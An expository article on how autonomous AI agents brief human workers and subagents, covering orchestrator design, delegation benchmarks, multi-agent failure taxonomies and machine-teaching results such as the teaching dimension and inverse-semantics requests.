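# Autonomous AI agents that must instruct humans or other AI agents to reach their goals

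## What it means for an AI agent to instruct someone

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its actions without needing approval for each one. In most current agents, software connects a large language model, a program that produces text, to tools such as a web browser, a telephone line or a payment card. These agents often cannot finish a task alone, so they pass parts of it to other models or pay people to do them. The outcome then depends partly on how well the agent explains what needs to be done.

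Suppose an agent has to open a shop, and one wall needs paint. The agent can choose the colour and pay the bill, but it cannot paint the wall itself. It has to find a painter who is free that week and tell them which wall to paint, in which colour, by what date and for how much money. It also has to answer the painter's questions, such as whether the old paint has to come off first and who will open the door in the morning. When the work is done, it has to check the wall using a photograph, a security camera or the word of somebody on the spot. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports a similar case, in which an agent running a San Francisco shop for the startup Andon Labs found painters on the listings site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards.

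The painter is the recipient, meaning the person or machine that receives the instructions. The brief is the message that hands over the task. It contains the goal, the context the recipient needs, the tools, the limits and the form of the result. For the wall, the context might include a damp patch near the window, the limits are the price and the date, and the result might be a finished wall plus a photograph.

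When the recipient is another model, the orchestrator is the model that divides a task, assigns the parts to other models and combines their results, and a subagent is a model instance that carries out one of those parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a piece of research, creates subagents to search the web, reads what they return and decides whether to create more. Anthropic's engineers found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. That list doesn't include background facts, although a subagent may need them more than the painter, who can look at the wall. A subagent has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and it doesn't contain anything the orchestrator has read but left out of the brief.

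Instructional skill is the ability to choose and word information so that a particular recipient succeeds. The recipient matters because "two coats of eggshell" is enough for a painter but little use to a shop assistant who has never used a paint roller.

### Instructing, teaching, delegating and persuading

An AI agent can instruct, teach, delegate to and persuade a painter in a single phone call. These acts differ in what they change in the recipient. Instructing changes what the recipient knows about a particular task. Teaching is instructing that leaves the recipient able to do similar tasks later without help. Delegating changes what the recipient is responsible for, and persuading changes what the recipient is willing to do.

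Definitions of delegation vary. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what users expect of the agents they hand tasks to, treats it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero use a broader definition, in which splitting a task into pieces counts as delegation only if responsibility and authority are also assigned, which brings in accountability for the outcome. This broader definition helps distinguish delegating from instructing. A shop owner who tells a trusted painter to do whatever seems best has delegated the painting with hardly any instruction, while someone who explains to a neighbour how to strip old paint has instructed without delegating anything.

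It is less clear what responsibility an AI agent has that it could pass on. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers at the San Francisco shop, so the company is responsible for their pay and legal protection whatever the agent tells them to do. A subagent is responsible only in a limited sense, because the orchestrator relies on it for one part of the work but nobody can sue it or dock its pay. Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless intend their framework for both AI and human recipients, and base it on factors such as reputation and verifiable results.

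Three examples illustrate the distinctions. The first is a brief to a subagent. One of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. An orchestrator can assign each subagent some of the companies and tell it where to look and how to format the names. This changes the subagent's information and, in the thin sense, its responsibility. Willingness hardly matters here. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberation. They argue that a current model complies with a request unless it triggers a hard violation of its safety training or system instructions.

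The brief also doesn't give the recipient a lasting ability, since the underlying model is the same after the task as before. In one borderline case, Anthropic's engineers had an agent try a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrite the tool's description so that later agents would avoid the same mistakes. Agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time without further help, although no model had learned anything. If teaching requires the recipient to gain the ability, rewriting the description improved a standing instruction but didn't teach the agents.

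Suppose a tutor is helping a pupil find *x* in the equation 3*x* + 5 = 20. The tutor knows that the answer is 5, but asks the pupil what happens when you subtract 5 from both sides. As an instruction for solving this one equation, the question is poor, because it gives the pupil less information than the tutor could and makes the work take longer. It makes sense only because the pupil will have to solve other equations without the tutor. The exercise was the pupil's responsibility from the start, so the tutor doesn't transfer any responsibility by asking. The agent that needs a wall painted has no comparable reason to withhold information, unless perhaps it expects to hire the same painter again and wants to explain less next time.

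Paying someone to run an errand is a different case again. Semafor, relaying a report by WIRED, describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer supply was low and paid a person to deliver more. Someone who takes such a job already knows how to do it and needs only an address, a quantity and a reason to go, which the fee provides. We would normally call this hiring rather than persuading, but both make the recipient willing to act, and an agent without money would have had to argue. Once the person accepts, they also take on responsibility for the delivery.

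The errand also shows that an agent can hire people without being good at instructing them. It required some instruction, but so little that almost any system able to write a sentence could have given it. Skill at instructing matters when the recipient could fail for lack of the right information, as the subagent and the pupil both could.

### Why an agent needs others

The most basic reason for using subagents is limited context. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent first saves its plan to an external memory, because the system cuts off text once the context window exceeds 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The subagents read in separate windows and send back condensed findings, so together they can cover far more material than one window holds. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the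 variance in performance.

The lead agent also saves time by starting three to five subagents at once, each of which can use three or more tools in parallel. Anthropic reports that these two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

A third reason is price, since a strong, expensive orchestrator can direct smaller, cheaper subagents. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This comparison does not isolate the value of dividing the work, because the multi-agent system also used more computation. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. Using cheaper subagents therefore does not guarantee a lower total cost, and Anthropic recommends multi-agent systems only for tasks valuable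 enough to justify the expense. In June 2025, it added that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could truly be done in parallel than research did. All these figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

Agents also turn to people for physical access and legal identity. Andon Labs told blooloop that a shop needs physical labour, such as painting walls and preventing theft, that general-purpose robots cannot yet do. An agent is not a legal person and cannot sign a lease in its own name, so the founders of Andon Labs signed for the shop, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. dev.ua, citing an interview with Business Insider, reports that the agent also had difficulty with permits.

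People on site also know things that the agent does not. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on a café where the managing agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. An agent that lacks local knowledge has to ask the people it instructs for it, or at least let them correct its instructions.

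An agent must weigh these reasons against the cost of handing work over. Tomašev and colleagues describe its options as doing the task itself, using a subagent whose capabilities it fully knows, turning to another agent it already trusts, or trying one it has never worked with. Each option has its own expected cost and level of confidence. The balance will shift as technology changes. Larger context windows would weaken the first reason for using subagents, and better robots would weaken the case for hiring painters, but legal identity for agents depends more on legislatures than on engineers. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 prediction by Davidson and Hadshar that human labour under AI direction will increase.

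### The claim about teaching, and the counterclaim

If agents depend on recipients in these ways, being able to explain things well may be valuable to them for reasons that discussions of AI and education tend to leave out. This bears on differential development, the policy of deliberately advancing some technologies or capabilities ahead of others because they are safer or more beneficial. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is a special case of a broader idea from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, described in the Alignment Forum's *Differential intellectual progress*, of putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of intellectual progress that increases it. Both ideas rest on the view that the order of arrival matters, since a protective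 technology that comes early can help people cope with a dangerous one that comes later.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note, proposes restricting large training runs aimed at systems that can automate AI research itself or produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage other capabilities, including forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, help in reaching agreements and "AI for rapid education and tuition". The note argues that decision-makers will need this help to keep up, because human thinking will not speed up much even if AI progress becomes extremely fast. *Keep The Future Human* takes a related position, favoring "Tool AI", which people use and control, over systems that combine autonomy,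 generality and high capability. An AI tutor seems to fit the description of Tool AI well.

Some people doubt that anyone can choose the order in which AI capabilities are developed. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, calls the choice between agents that take over entire jobs and tools that assist workers a false one. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects this as technological determinism and argues that differential development is achievable. Even if the order can be chosen, advancing a capability early has the intended effect only if it helps people more than it helps the AI systems they are worried about. Forethought's note argues that education would help decision-makers, but it does not address how much the ability to teach would help an autonomous agent.

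The claim at issue is that the ability to teach people helps people but gives autonomous agents little they could use for their own ends, so developers can advance it early without making agents more capable. This has some intuitive appeal because it is the pupil who gains the new ability. An agent that can already solve an equation gains nothing when a pupil learns to solve it too, and the pupil then depends less on a machine to do it.

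The counterclaim is that agents need the same skill as tutors. An agent that cannot hold a brush, or cannot fit its task into one context window, has to reach its goal through recipients. It must judge what each of them already knows, decide what to add and put it in words they can act on. Tomašev and colleagues make part of this point when they write that delegating agents need good models of the capabilities of the humans and AIs they delegate to. A tutor likewise needs a good model of the pupil. On this view, instructional skill helps an agent whatever its goal is, and training a system to explain algebra to a student would also make it better at explaining a job to a hired worker. How far the two positions conflict depends on how much of a tutor's skill carries over to writing a brief, and on how often agents will have to rely on recipients who need a lot of explanation.

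## How an orchestrator briefs its subagents

Subagents are the easiest recipients to study. They rarely refuse work, and software can record every brief and reply, so researchers can trace a failed task back to the message that started it. Anthropic's research system is a useful main example because its engineers described both how it works and what went wrong. Their results are from June 2025, when the system used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may need less help with delegation.

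### One cycle of briefing

When a user asks a question, the lead agent, Anthropic's name for its orchestrator, writes out its reasoning before delegating anything. It considers how complex the question is, which tools suit it, how many subagents to create and what each should do. Anthropic reports that early versions did this badly, with agents creating 50 subagents for simple queries, so its engineers added rules of thumb to the lead agent's prompt, the standing instructions that guide it. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls (single uses of a tool such as web search). A direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents. Some of the system's skill at dividing work therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt rather than from the model.

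The lead agent then writes a brief for each subagent. Anthropic's engineers require four things in a brief, and each prevents a different failure. A clear objective keeps the subagent from answering a related but different question. A set format lets the lead agent easily merge, for example, ten lists of company directors. Guidance on sources keeps a subagent from searching the public web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Human testers also noticed that early agents preferred pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, and adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped to fix this. Task boundaries keep two subagents from running the same searches while another topic is left uncovered.

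The subagents then run in parallel. After each search, a subagent evaluates the results, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query, but it has no contact with the other subagents. In the June 2025 version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent waited for all the subagents to finish and could not steer one that had already started. Subagents could not get questions answered while they worked, so the brief had to answer them in advance.

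The lead agent then combines the findings and either ends the research or revises its plan and creates more subagents with new briefs. It can correct a bad brief at this point, but doing so requires another round. At the end, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the finished report to find a source for each claim.

### Two briefs for the same task

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". To see how this goes wrong, suppose a tractor manufacturer asks whether the chips in its engine controllers are likely to run short again in the next two years. The orchestrator decides to use three subagents: one for the causes of the 2021 shortage, one for new factory capacity and one for demand. A poor brief for the subagent working on capacity would be:

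> Research the semiconductor shortage.

The subagent has to guess which shortage, which chips and which years. It searches for the phrase, finds articles about car factories that stopped production in 2021, and summarizes them accurately. Nothing in its context window mentions tractors or the next two years, so it can't notice the mistake. If the other two subagents receive the same brief, only chance keeps them from overlapping. In Anthropic's example, one subagent explored the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The orchestrator in the tractor example could end up with three competent reports and no figure for future capacity.

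A good brief for the same subagent might be:

> **Goal:** Find out how much new factory capacity for older types of chip (28 nanometres and larger) is due to open in the next two years.  
> **Context:** The user makes tractors and wants to know whether the chips in its engine controllers could run short. Those are older chips, so leave out factories for phone or AI chips. Other subagents are covering the 2021 shortage and future demand.  
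> **Tools and sources:** Use web search and the page reader. Start with manufacturers' annual reports and investor presentations. Use news articles only to find those documents.  
> **Limits:** Stop after about 15 tool calls. Do not estimate a figure that no source gives. If two sources disagree, report both.  
> **Result:** Return a table with company, site, chip type, planned monthly output, opening date and source, then a short list of what you could not find.

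This time the subagent goes to the annual reports. It skips a large new factory for phone chips, and when a news story and an investor presentation give different opening dates for the same plant, it records both. It stops after 15 calls, leaving some cells of the table empty. The orchestrator can compare the table with the demand figures from another subagent, and the list of missing items needs little change to serve as a brief for the next round.

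The extra words in the good brief are easy to add, but the orchestrator must first have found out that engine controllers use older chips. If it is wrong about that, the subagent will collect the wrong figures, and the brief will have steered it away from pages that might have exposed the error. A subagent with a vague brief might still come across the right ones.

### A subagent in four parts

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, give a formal version of this process. They specify a subagent as

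Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*)

where *I* is the instruction, which contains the current objective and the criteria for success, *C* is the context that the orchestrator has selected for this subtask, *T* is the set of tools the subagent may use, and *M* is the model that does the work. Instruction and context form the subagent's working memory, while tools and model determine its capabilities.

The orchestrator can take only two actions. Delegate(Φ) creates a subagent with the given specification and brings back its result, and Finish(*y*) ends the task with the answer *y*. AOrchestra's orchestrator never searches the web or runs code itself, so everything it achieves goes through a brief. The subagent returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed. The system's overall aim is to maximise the expected value of

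1{success} − λ × cost

where 1{success} equals 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. By this measure, another attempt is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than λ times what it costs.

Anthropic's four requirements mostly fall under AOrchestra's instruction, with some overlap with its tools. AOrchestra adds context as a separate part. It also adds the choice of model, which determines the recipient and doesn't need to be included in the brief.

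Ruan and colleagues tested how much context an orchestrator should pass to its subagents, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require web search, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The subagents received only an instruction in one condition, everything the orchestrator had seen in another, and a selection of that context in the third. The reported average success rates are 86%, 84% and 96% respectively, but these don't match the breakdown by difficulty in the same table. The percentages in that breakdown fit only a sample of 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard tasks, which gives averages of 84%, 84% and 92%. By this calculation, subagents given selected context solved 46 tasks, compared with 42 in each of the other conditions.

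Four tasks is a small margin, but Ruan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Subagents without context lacked clues from earlier steps, and subagents with all of it had to work through irrelevant material. The test may also understate the value of context, because AOrchestra's template for GAIA shows every subagent the user's original question. A subagent in that experiment could use the question to fill gaps in its brief, which the subagent researching chips could not do.

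In one worked case, a detailed brief went wrong. The task was to find how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. In its first brief, the orchestrator suggested museum catalogue numbers that belonged to unrelated drawings. The subagent reported this, and in the second brief the orchestrator ruled those numbers out and proposed the right set, but still guessed that the figures were from the Tang dynasty. By the third brief, it had corrected this to Qing dynasty jade. The fifth subagent ran out of time after noticing that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed that observation to the sixth. The orchestrator gave the correct answer, 11, on the tenth and last allowed attempt, after spending about $3.

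The orchestrator recovered because the subagents' reports included what had failed. AOrchestra's template for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer, requires the orchestrator to tell each new subagent which steps worked, so that it can repeat them, and which approaches failed, so that it can avoid them. The new subagent has to repeat steps because it starts on a fresh copy of the machine, without any software that the previous one installed.

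### How well current models delegate

Ruan and colleagues measured fairly directly how much the orchestrator matters by swapping it while keeping the same subagents. On GAIA, the system solved 80% of the tasks when Gemini 3 Flash filled both roles, and 57% when Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, replaced it as orchestrator. Further training of the small model recovered about half of the loss. The gap must come from the orchestrator, but it reflects how the orchestrator split the task and judged the results as well as how it worded the briefs.

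In August 2026, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues) compared ten orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. Every orchestrator chose its subagents from the same pool of six cheaper models. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer questions themselves, and they saw only part of the task material, so they could not make up for weak delegation by doing the job alone. GPT-5.4 came first with an average score of 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Qwen3-30b-a3b, a small open model, came last with 25.2.

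The task closest to managing a team is a treasure hunt on a hidden nine-by-nine map. The orchestrator stays at the base and creates scouts, which explore quickly, collect keys and open chests, and carriers, which move slowly and bring the chests back. Only delivered chests count, so the orchestrator has to keep assigning new objectives as the scouts uncover the map. GPT-5.4 did best, recovering about 10% of the available value, while two of the ten models recovered nothing. Poor briefing does not fully explain these low scores, because the orchestrators were briefing weak models, none of which scored above about 2% when they tried the treasure hunt alone.

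Gao and colleagues also had a language model read the records and grade each orchestrator on splitting the task, on creating and briefing subagents, and on combining their results. To earn a high mark for briefing, an orchestrator had to give each subagent a necessary role that didn't overlap with the others and a task that was "concrete, bounded, and actionable". Roles such as "help me think" counted as failures. Orchestrators were consistently weakest at combining results, especially those using weaker models. But in the treasure hunt, in diagnosing software faults and in reviewing papers from several perspectives, they had more trouble with creating and briefing subagents.

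The grader scored the quality of the orchestrator's actions, not the correctness of the final answer. Gao and colleagues compared its scores with a human annotator's on 50 records per task and found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, which is high enough to compare groups of models but too low to read much into small differences. If the ranking holds, current orchestrators are better at delegating work than at interpreting what their subagents report. A brief that asks for sources and a fixed format makes it easier to decide which of several conflicting reports to believe, though making that decision is not itself instructing.

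In *The Harness Effect*, Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) ran six models in the same harness, which is the software around a model that assembles its context, offers it tools and passes work to subagents. They measured how often each model completed tasks that required delegation, and the results appear to show that delegation requires a minimum level of ability.

| Orchestrating model | Completion rate on delegation tasks |
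|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

Sayed Ali and colleagues conclude that only Palmyra X6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 delegate reliably enough to use, and they recommend switching delegation off for weaker models. All of them work for Writer, which sells both the harness and Palmyra X6, the top-ranked model. They disclose this, and they published the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did practically as well, but the evidence is thin for other reasons too. The study used 22 tasks across nine areas, so only a handful can have involved delegation, and language models judged the results. The study also had no comparison without subagents, because Writer's older software could not delegate. Some models may therefore have failed these tasks simply because the tasks were hard.

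Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 as orchestrators. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second in each, while GLM 5.1 came fifth of ten in SwarmBench and fourth of six in Writer's test. Together with the Qwen3-8B result, these rankings suggest that stronger models delegate better, but they don't establish a threshold below which delegation stops working. Even the leading models in Writer's test failed about one delegated task in seven.

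### When several agents do worse than one

A well-briefed team can still do worse than a single agent. Anthropic's team used more computation to achieve its 90.2% gain, and Anthropic did not report how a single Opus 4 agent would have done with the same amount. It found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's tokens did, so part of the advantage teams had in 2025 may disappear when a better model works alone.

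In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more computation. A team with a central orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions and pool the answers. The best team did 9.2% better on web browsing, but every kind of team did worse on planning tasks in a game, by between 39% and 70%.

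Planning suffers because each step depends on the ones before it. If one step uses up a material that a later step needs, the agent responsible for the later step has to be told. A single agent keeps the whole history in one place, but a team has to compress it into messages and loses some of it, which Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". A better brief would lose less. But their worst result, the 70% fall, came from independent agents that never exchanged messages, so no orchestrator's brief could have caused it. Splitting a fixed token budget among several agents also leaves each with less for reasoning and tool use, whatever the brief contains.

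Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. If this holds generally, orchestrators will have less reason to use subagents on any given task as models improve, though people will also give agents harder tasks. In AOrchestra, Gemini 3 Flash alone solved 49% of the GAIA tasks, and the orchestrated version solved 80%. The two results may not conflict, because AOrchestra spent about $0.79 per task against $0.07 for the single agent, while Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed. Their statistical model also explains only 37% of the variation in performance, so 45% is a rough guide at best.

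In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gao and colleagues let a single agent keep reasoning and revising until it had spent as much as the team. The team still did better on three of four tasks, the exception being diagnosing software faults. On writing long survey articles, for example, it scored 40.5 against the single agent's 31.3. However, Gao and colleagues chose their tasks to suit teams, and the orchestrator could use five models besides Haiku, so the team's advantage may have come partly from those models.

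### Which failures the brief causes

The most widely used classification of these failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which studied records from seven multi-agent frameworks running on models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen2.5. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 records. Human annotators applied the scheme with high agreement (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model applied the scheme to a larger collection of 1,642 records.

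The 14 kinds fall into three groups, as described in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026). System design issues include agents that violate their task or role specifications and tasks that have no stopping condition. Inter-agent misalignment covers coordination breakdowns, such as agents drifting off task or ignoring what another agent reported. Task verification covers missing or mistaken checks of the results.

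*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an earlier sample of just over 200 records as 41.8% for the first group, under its older name of "specification issues", 36.9% for misalignment and 21.3% for verification. The categories describe what went wrong, which is often different from why, so the share of failures caused by bad briefs could be higher or lower than 41.8%. An agent that ignores a clear instruction counts as a specification issue, and so does one that keeps repeating a step it has already completed. Some failures that a better brief would have prevented count as misalignment.

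*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) briefly defines most of the failures. The table below uses these definitions to separate failures where the brief is a likely cause from those with other likely causes.

| Failure | When the brief is a likely cause | When something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | Two instructions conflict | The instruction was clear and the subagent ignored it |
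| Failing to ask for clarification | The wording was ambiguous | The system gave the subagent nobody to ask |
| Withholding information | The orchestrator left out something it knew | The subagent left it out of its report |
| Drifting off the task | The brief set no boundaries | The subagent lost track during a long run |
| Repeating steps | The brief omitted what earlier attempts had done | The subagent got stuck in a loop |
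| Stopping too early | The brief gave no test for being finished | The subagent misjudged its progress |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Rarely | The orchestrator misread or skipped a report |
| Approving a wrong result | The brief gave no criteria for success | The checker made a mistake |

Anthropic's semiconductor case belongs in the middle column because the subagents were capable of the searches and the remedy was more detailed task descriptions. The first attempt at the zodiac question also belongs there, since the orchestrator supplied false catalogue numbers. Creating 50 subagents for a simple query was a mistake in splitting the task, which the orchestrator made before it briefed any of them.

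*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also counted these failures in its own agent system, which investigates problems by following a graph of evidence. Repeating steps was the most common of these at 15.7%, followed by disobeying the specification at 11.8%, drifting off the task at 7.4% and failing to ask for clarification at 6.8%. Withholding information, the failure that sounds most like a bad brief, accounted for just 0.8%. These figures describe one system and cannot show how many of the agents that drifted had received a vague brief. To find out, researchers would have to rewrite the brief, run the same subagent again and see whether it still failed.

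Checking subagents' results limits the damage from mistakes that the brief did not cause. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams that simply pooled independent results, but only 4.4 in teams whose orchestrator checked results before combining them. Checking won't help much if the orchestrator judges reports badly, and SwarmBench suggests that many orchestrators still do.

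It is less clear how many of these problems better models will remove. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that improving the underlying models will not be enough, because even a group of capable individuals can fail if it is badly organised. They based that view on models several generations older than those in SwarmBench, where a stronger orchestrator with the same pool of helpers could double the average score. But a more capable subagent still cannot know what the orchestrator left out of the brief.

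Missing information becomes a bigger problem when agents do not share a workspace. The agents in Cemri and colleagues' records did share one, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context and may work for different people. It finds that failing to ask for clarification and departing from the specification both become more acute problems in this setting. Letting subagents ask questions before they start would resolve some of the ambiguity, but the orchestrator must be able to answer while the work is under way, which Anthropic's lead agent could not do in June 2025.

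## Fitting instructions to what the recipient can do

The brief in the tractor example did not explain how to open a web page, because the orchestrator could assume that any subagent knew how. Every instruction leaves something out because the instructor assumes the recipient can manage without it. Researchers in machine teaching, which studies how a teacher should choose examples for a particular learner, have calculated what happens in simple cases when such assumptions are right or wrong.

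### Two examples instead of ten

Suppose 1,000 parcels are lined up from lightest to heaviest, and a courier adds a surcharge above a certain weight. A new clerk has to learn where the surcharge starts, which is at parcel 618. A teacher who knows this can show the clerk that parcel 617 has no surcharge and parcel 618 has one. The clerk can then tell which of the other parcels have the surcharge.

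Without a teacher, the clerk could pick parcels and look up their prices, ideally starting in the middle. Parcel 500 has no surcharge, so the clerk tries parcel 750, which has one. The cut-off is therefore above 500 and no higher than 750. There are 1,001 possible cut-offs, counting the case where no parcel has a surcharge, and each lookup rules out about half of those that remain, so the clerk needs about ten lookups. A clerk who only sees parcels drawn at random can't be sure of the cut-off until both 617 and 618 turn up, which takes 1,500 draws on average.

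*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a cut-off on a continuous line. To place the cut-off within a thousandth of the line's length, a learner needs around 1,000 random examples, about ten questions, or two examples from a teacher. The teacher's advantage grows with precision, since finding the cut-off among a million parcels would take twenty questions but still only two examples from a teacher.

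Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report whose journal version appeared in 1995, call the number of examples a teacher needs the teaching dimension:

TD(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of ( min over τ in *T*(*c*) of |τ| )

Here *C* is the set of rules the learner considers possible, *T*(*c*) contains every set of labelled examples that fits rule *c* and no other rule in *C*, and |τ| is the number of examples in one such set. The formula takes the fewest examples that single out each rule and gives the largest of these numbers, which is 2 for cut-offs.

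Goldman and Kearns's teacher doesn't have to know how the learner reasons, because the examples must work for any learner that drops a rule once an example contradicts it. This requirement also prevents the teacher and learner from using a private code in which parcel 618 simply means "rule 618". But the teacher must know *C*, the set of rules the learner considers possible. If the clerk thinks the surcharge might stop again for very heavy parcels, two examples are no longer enough, and the teacher has to show parcel 1,000 as well. If the clerk thinks any combination of parcels might carry the surcharge, the teacher has to show all 1,000.

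A small change in what the learner considers possible can greatly change how many examples the teacher needs. If the learner knows only that at most one of 1,000 fuses is faulty, the teacher can convey that number 400 is faulty with one example, but has to show every fuse to convey that none is, because each one rules out only a single possibility. If the learner already knows that exactly one is faulty, the teaching dimension falls from 1,000 to 1. Goldman and Kearns use a case with this structure to show how hard it can be to teach a set of rules that looks simple. A teacher who can talk would just say "they all work", but the listener has to know what a working fuse is.

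### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

Many learners don't treat examples as literally as the clerk does. Suppose a learner has to estimate the slope θ of a line *y* = θ*x* and uses ridge regression, a common method that pulls estimates towards zero so that a few unusual data points don't distort them. After one example (*x*, *y*), its estimate is

θ = *xy* / (*x*² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the pull. Zhu and colleagues imagine a teacher who wants to convey a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1. The accurate example (1, 1) would leave the learner at ½, so the teacher exaggerates and gives (1, 2), which produces 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. If λ is really 2, the same example produces only ⅔. If λ is 0, it produces 2.

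*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) gives the minimum number of examples for ridge regression and two related methods, for a teacher who knows which method the learner uses. A teacher who doesn't know λ can test the learner. If the learner has seen the example (1, 2) and answers ⅔ when asked for *y* at *x* = 1, the teacher can work out that λ is 2. Giving the same example again then brings the slope to exactly 1. Real answers contain some error, so the teacher would normally have to ask more than once. The learner can make the correction instead if it knows that the teacher assumed λ = 1. It can then treat (1, 2) as (1, 3), much as an experienced painter discounts instructions meant for a beginner.

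A teacher who must give the same examples to learners with different values of λ cannot teach them all perfectly. Zhu and colleagues describe two compromises the teacher can make, either helping the worst-off learner as much as possible or aiming for the best average result. An orchestrator that sends one brief to several different models has to make a similar choice.

### Asking for the right table leg

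A robot that needs physical help has to choose which sentences to say rather than which examples to show. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of small robots that assemble an IKEA table by following a 48-step plan. The control software detects failures by comparing the parts' actual positions with those the plan requires, and in the experiments it found one about every two minutes. For each failure, it works out what a person could do to fix it, such as handing over a particular leg, and has to put this into words for someone who hasn't been watching.

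The software generates candidate sentences from a small grammar and scores each by the probability that a listener will take the intended action. In a simplified form, the score is

score(*w*) = *f*(*w*, *d*) / Σ *f*(*w*, *a*)

where *f*(*w*, *a*) measures how well the words *w* fit an action *a*, *d* is the action the robot needs, and the sum covers every action the listener might consider. The full version also adds up the different objects that each phrase could refer to. Tellex and colleagues call the method inverse semantics because it takes a model built to interpret human commands and runs it in the other direction.

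Suppose the room contains three white legs and the robot needs the one on the black table. "Give me the white leg" fits all three equally well, say at 0.9. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" fits the right leg at 0.8, slightly lower because it contains one more phrase that might not match, and the other two at 0.05 each. Software that simply looked for the best fit would choose the short sentence. The scores that take the listener into account are

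- short request: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.33
- long request: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.89

The extra words help because they rule out the other legs, just as parcel 617 rules out the lower cut-offs.

Tellex and colleagues first tested the requests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers looked at a picture of the scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

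| How the request was produced | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Always "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47.0% |
| Words that best fit the action | 52.3% |
| Words most likely to make the listener choose the action | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 94.0% |

The two automatic methods that searched for words used the same grammar and the same model of word meanings, so the 12-point gap between them fairly measures what modelling the listener adds. The researchers' own requests did much better than either method's. The researchers had refined these requests by testing them on Mechanical Turk workers, so they could predict real recipients' reactions better than the software could. The software also had few prepositions to choose from, and many workers confused the leg "near" the black table with the leg "under" it.

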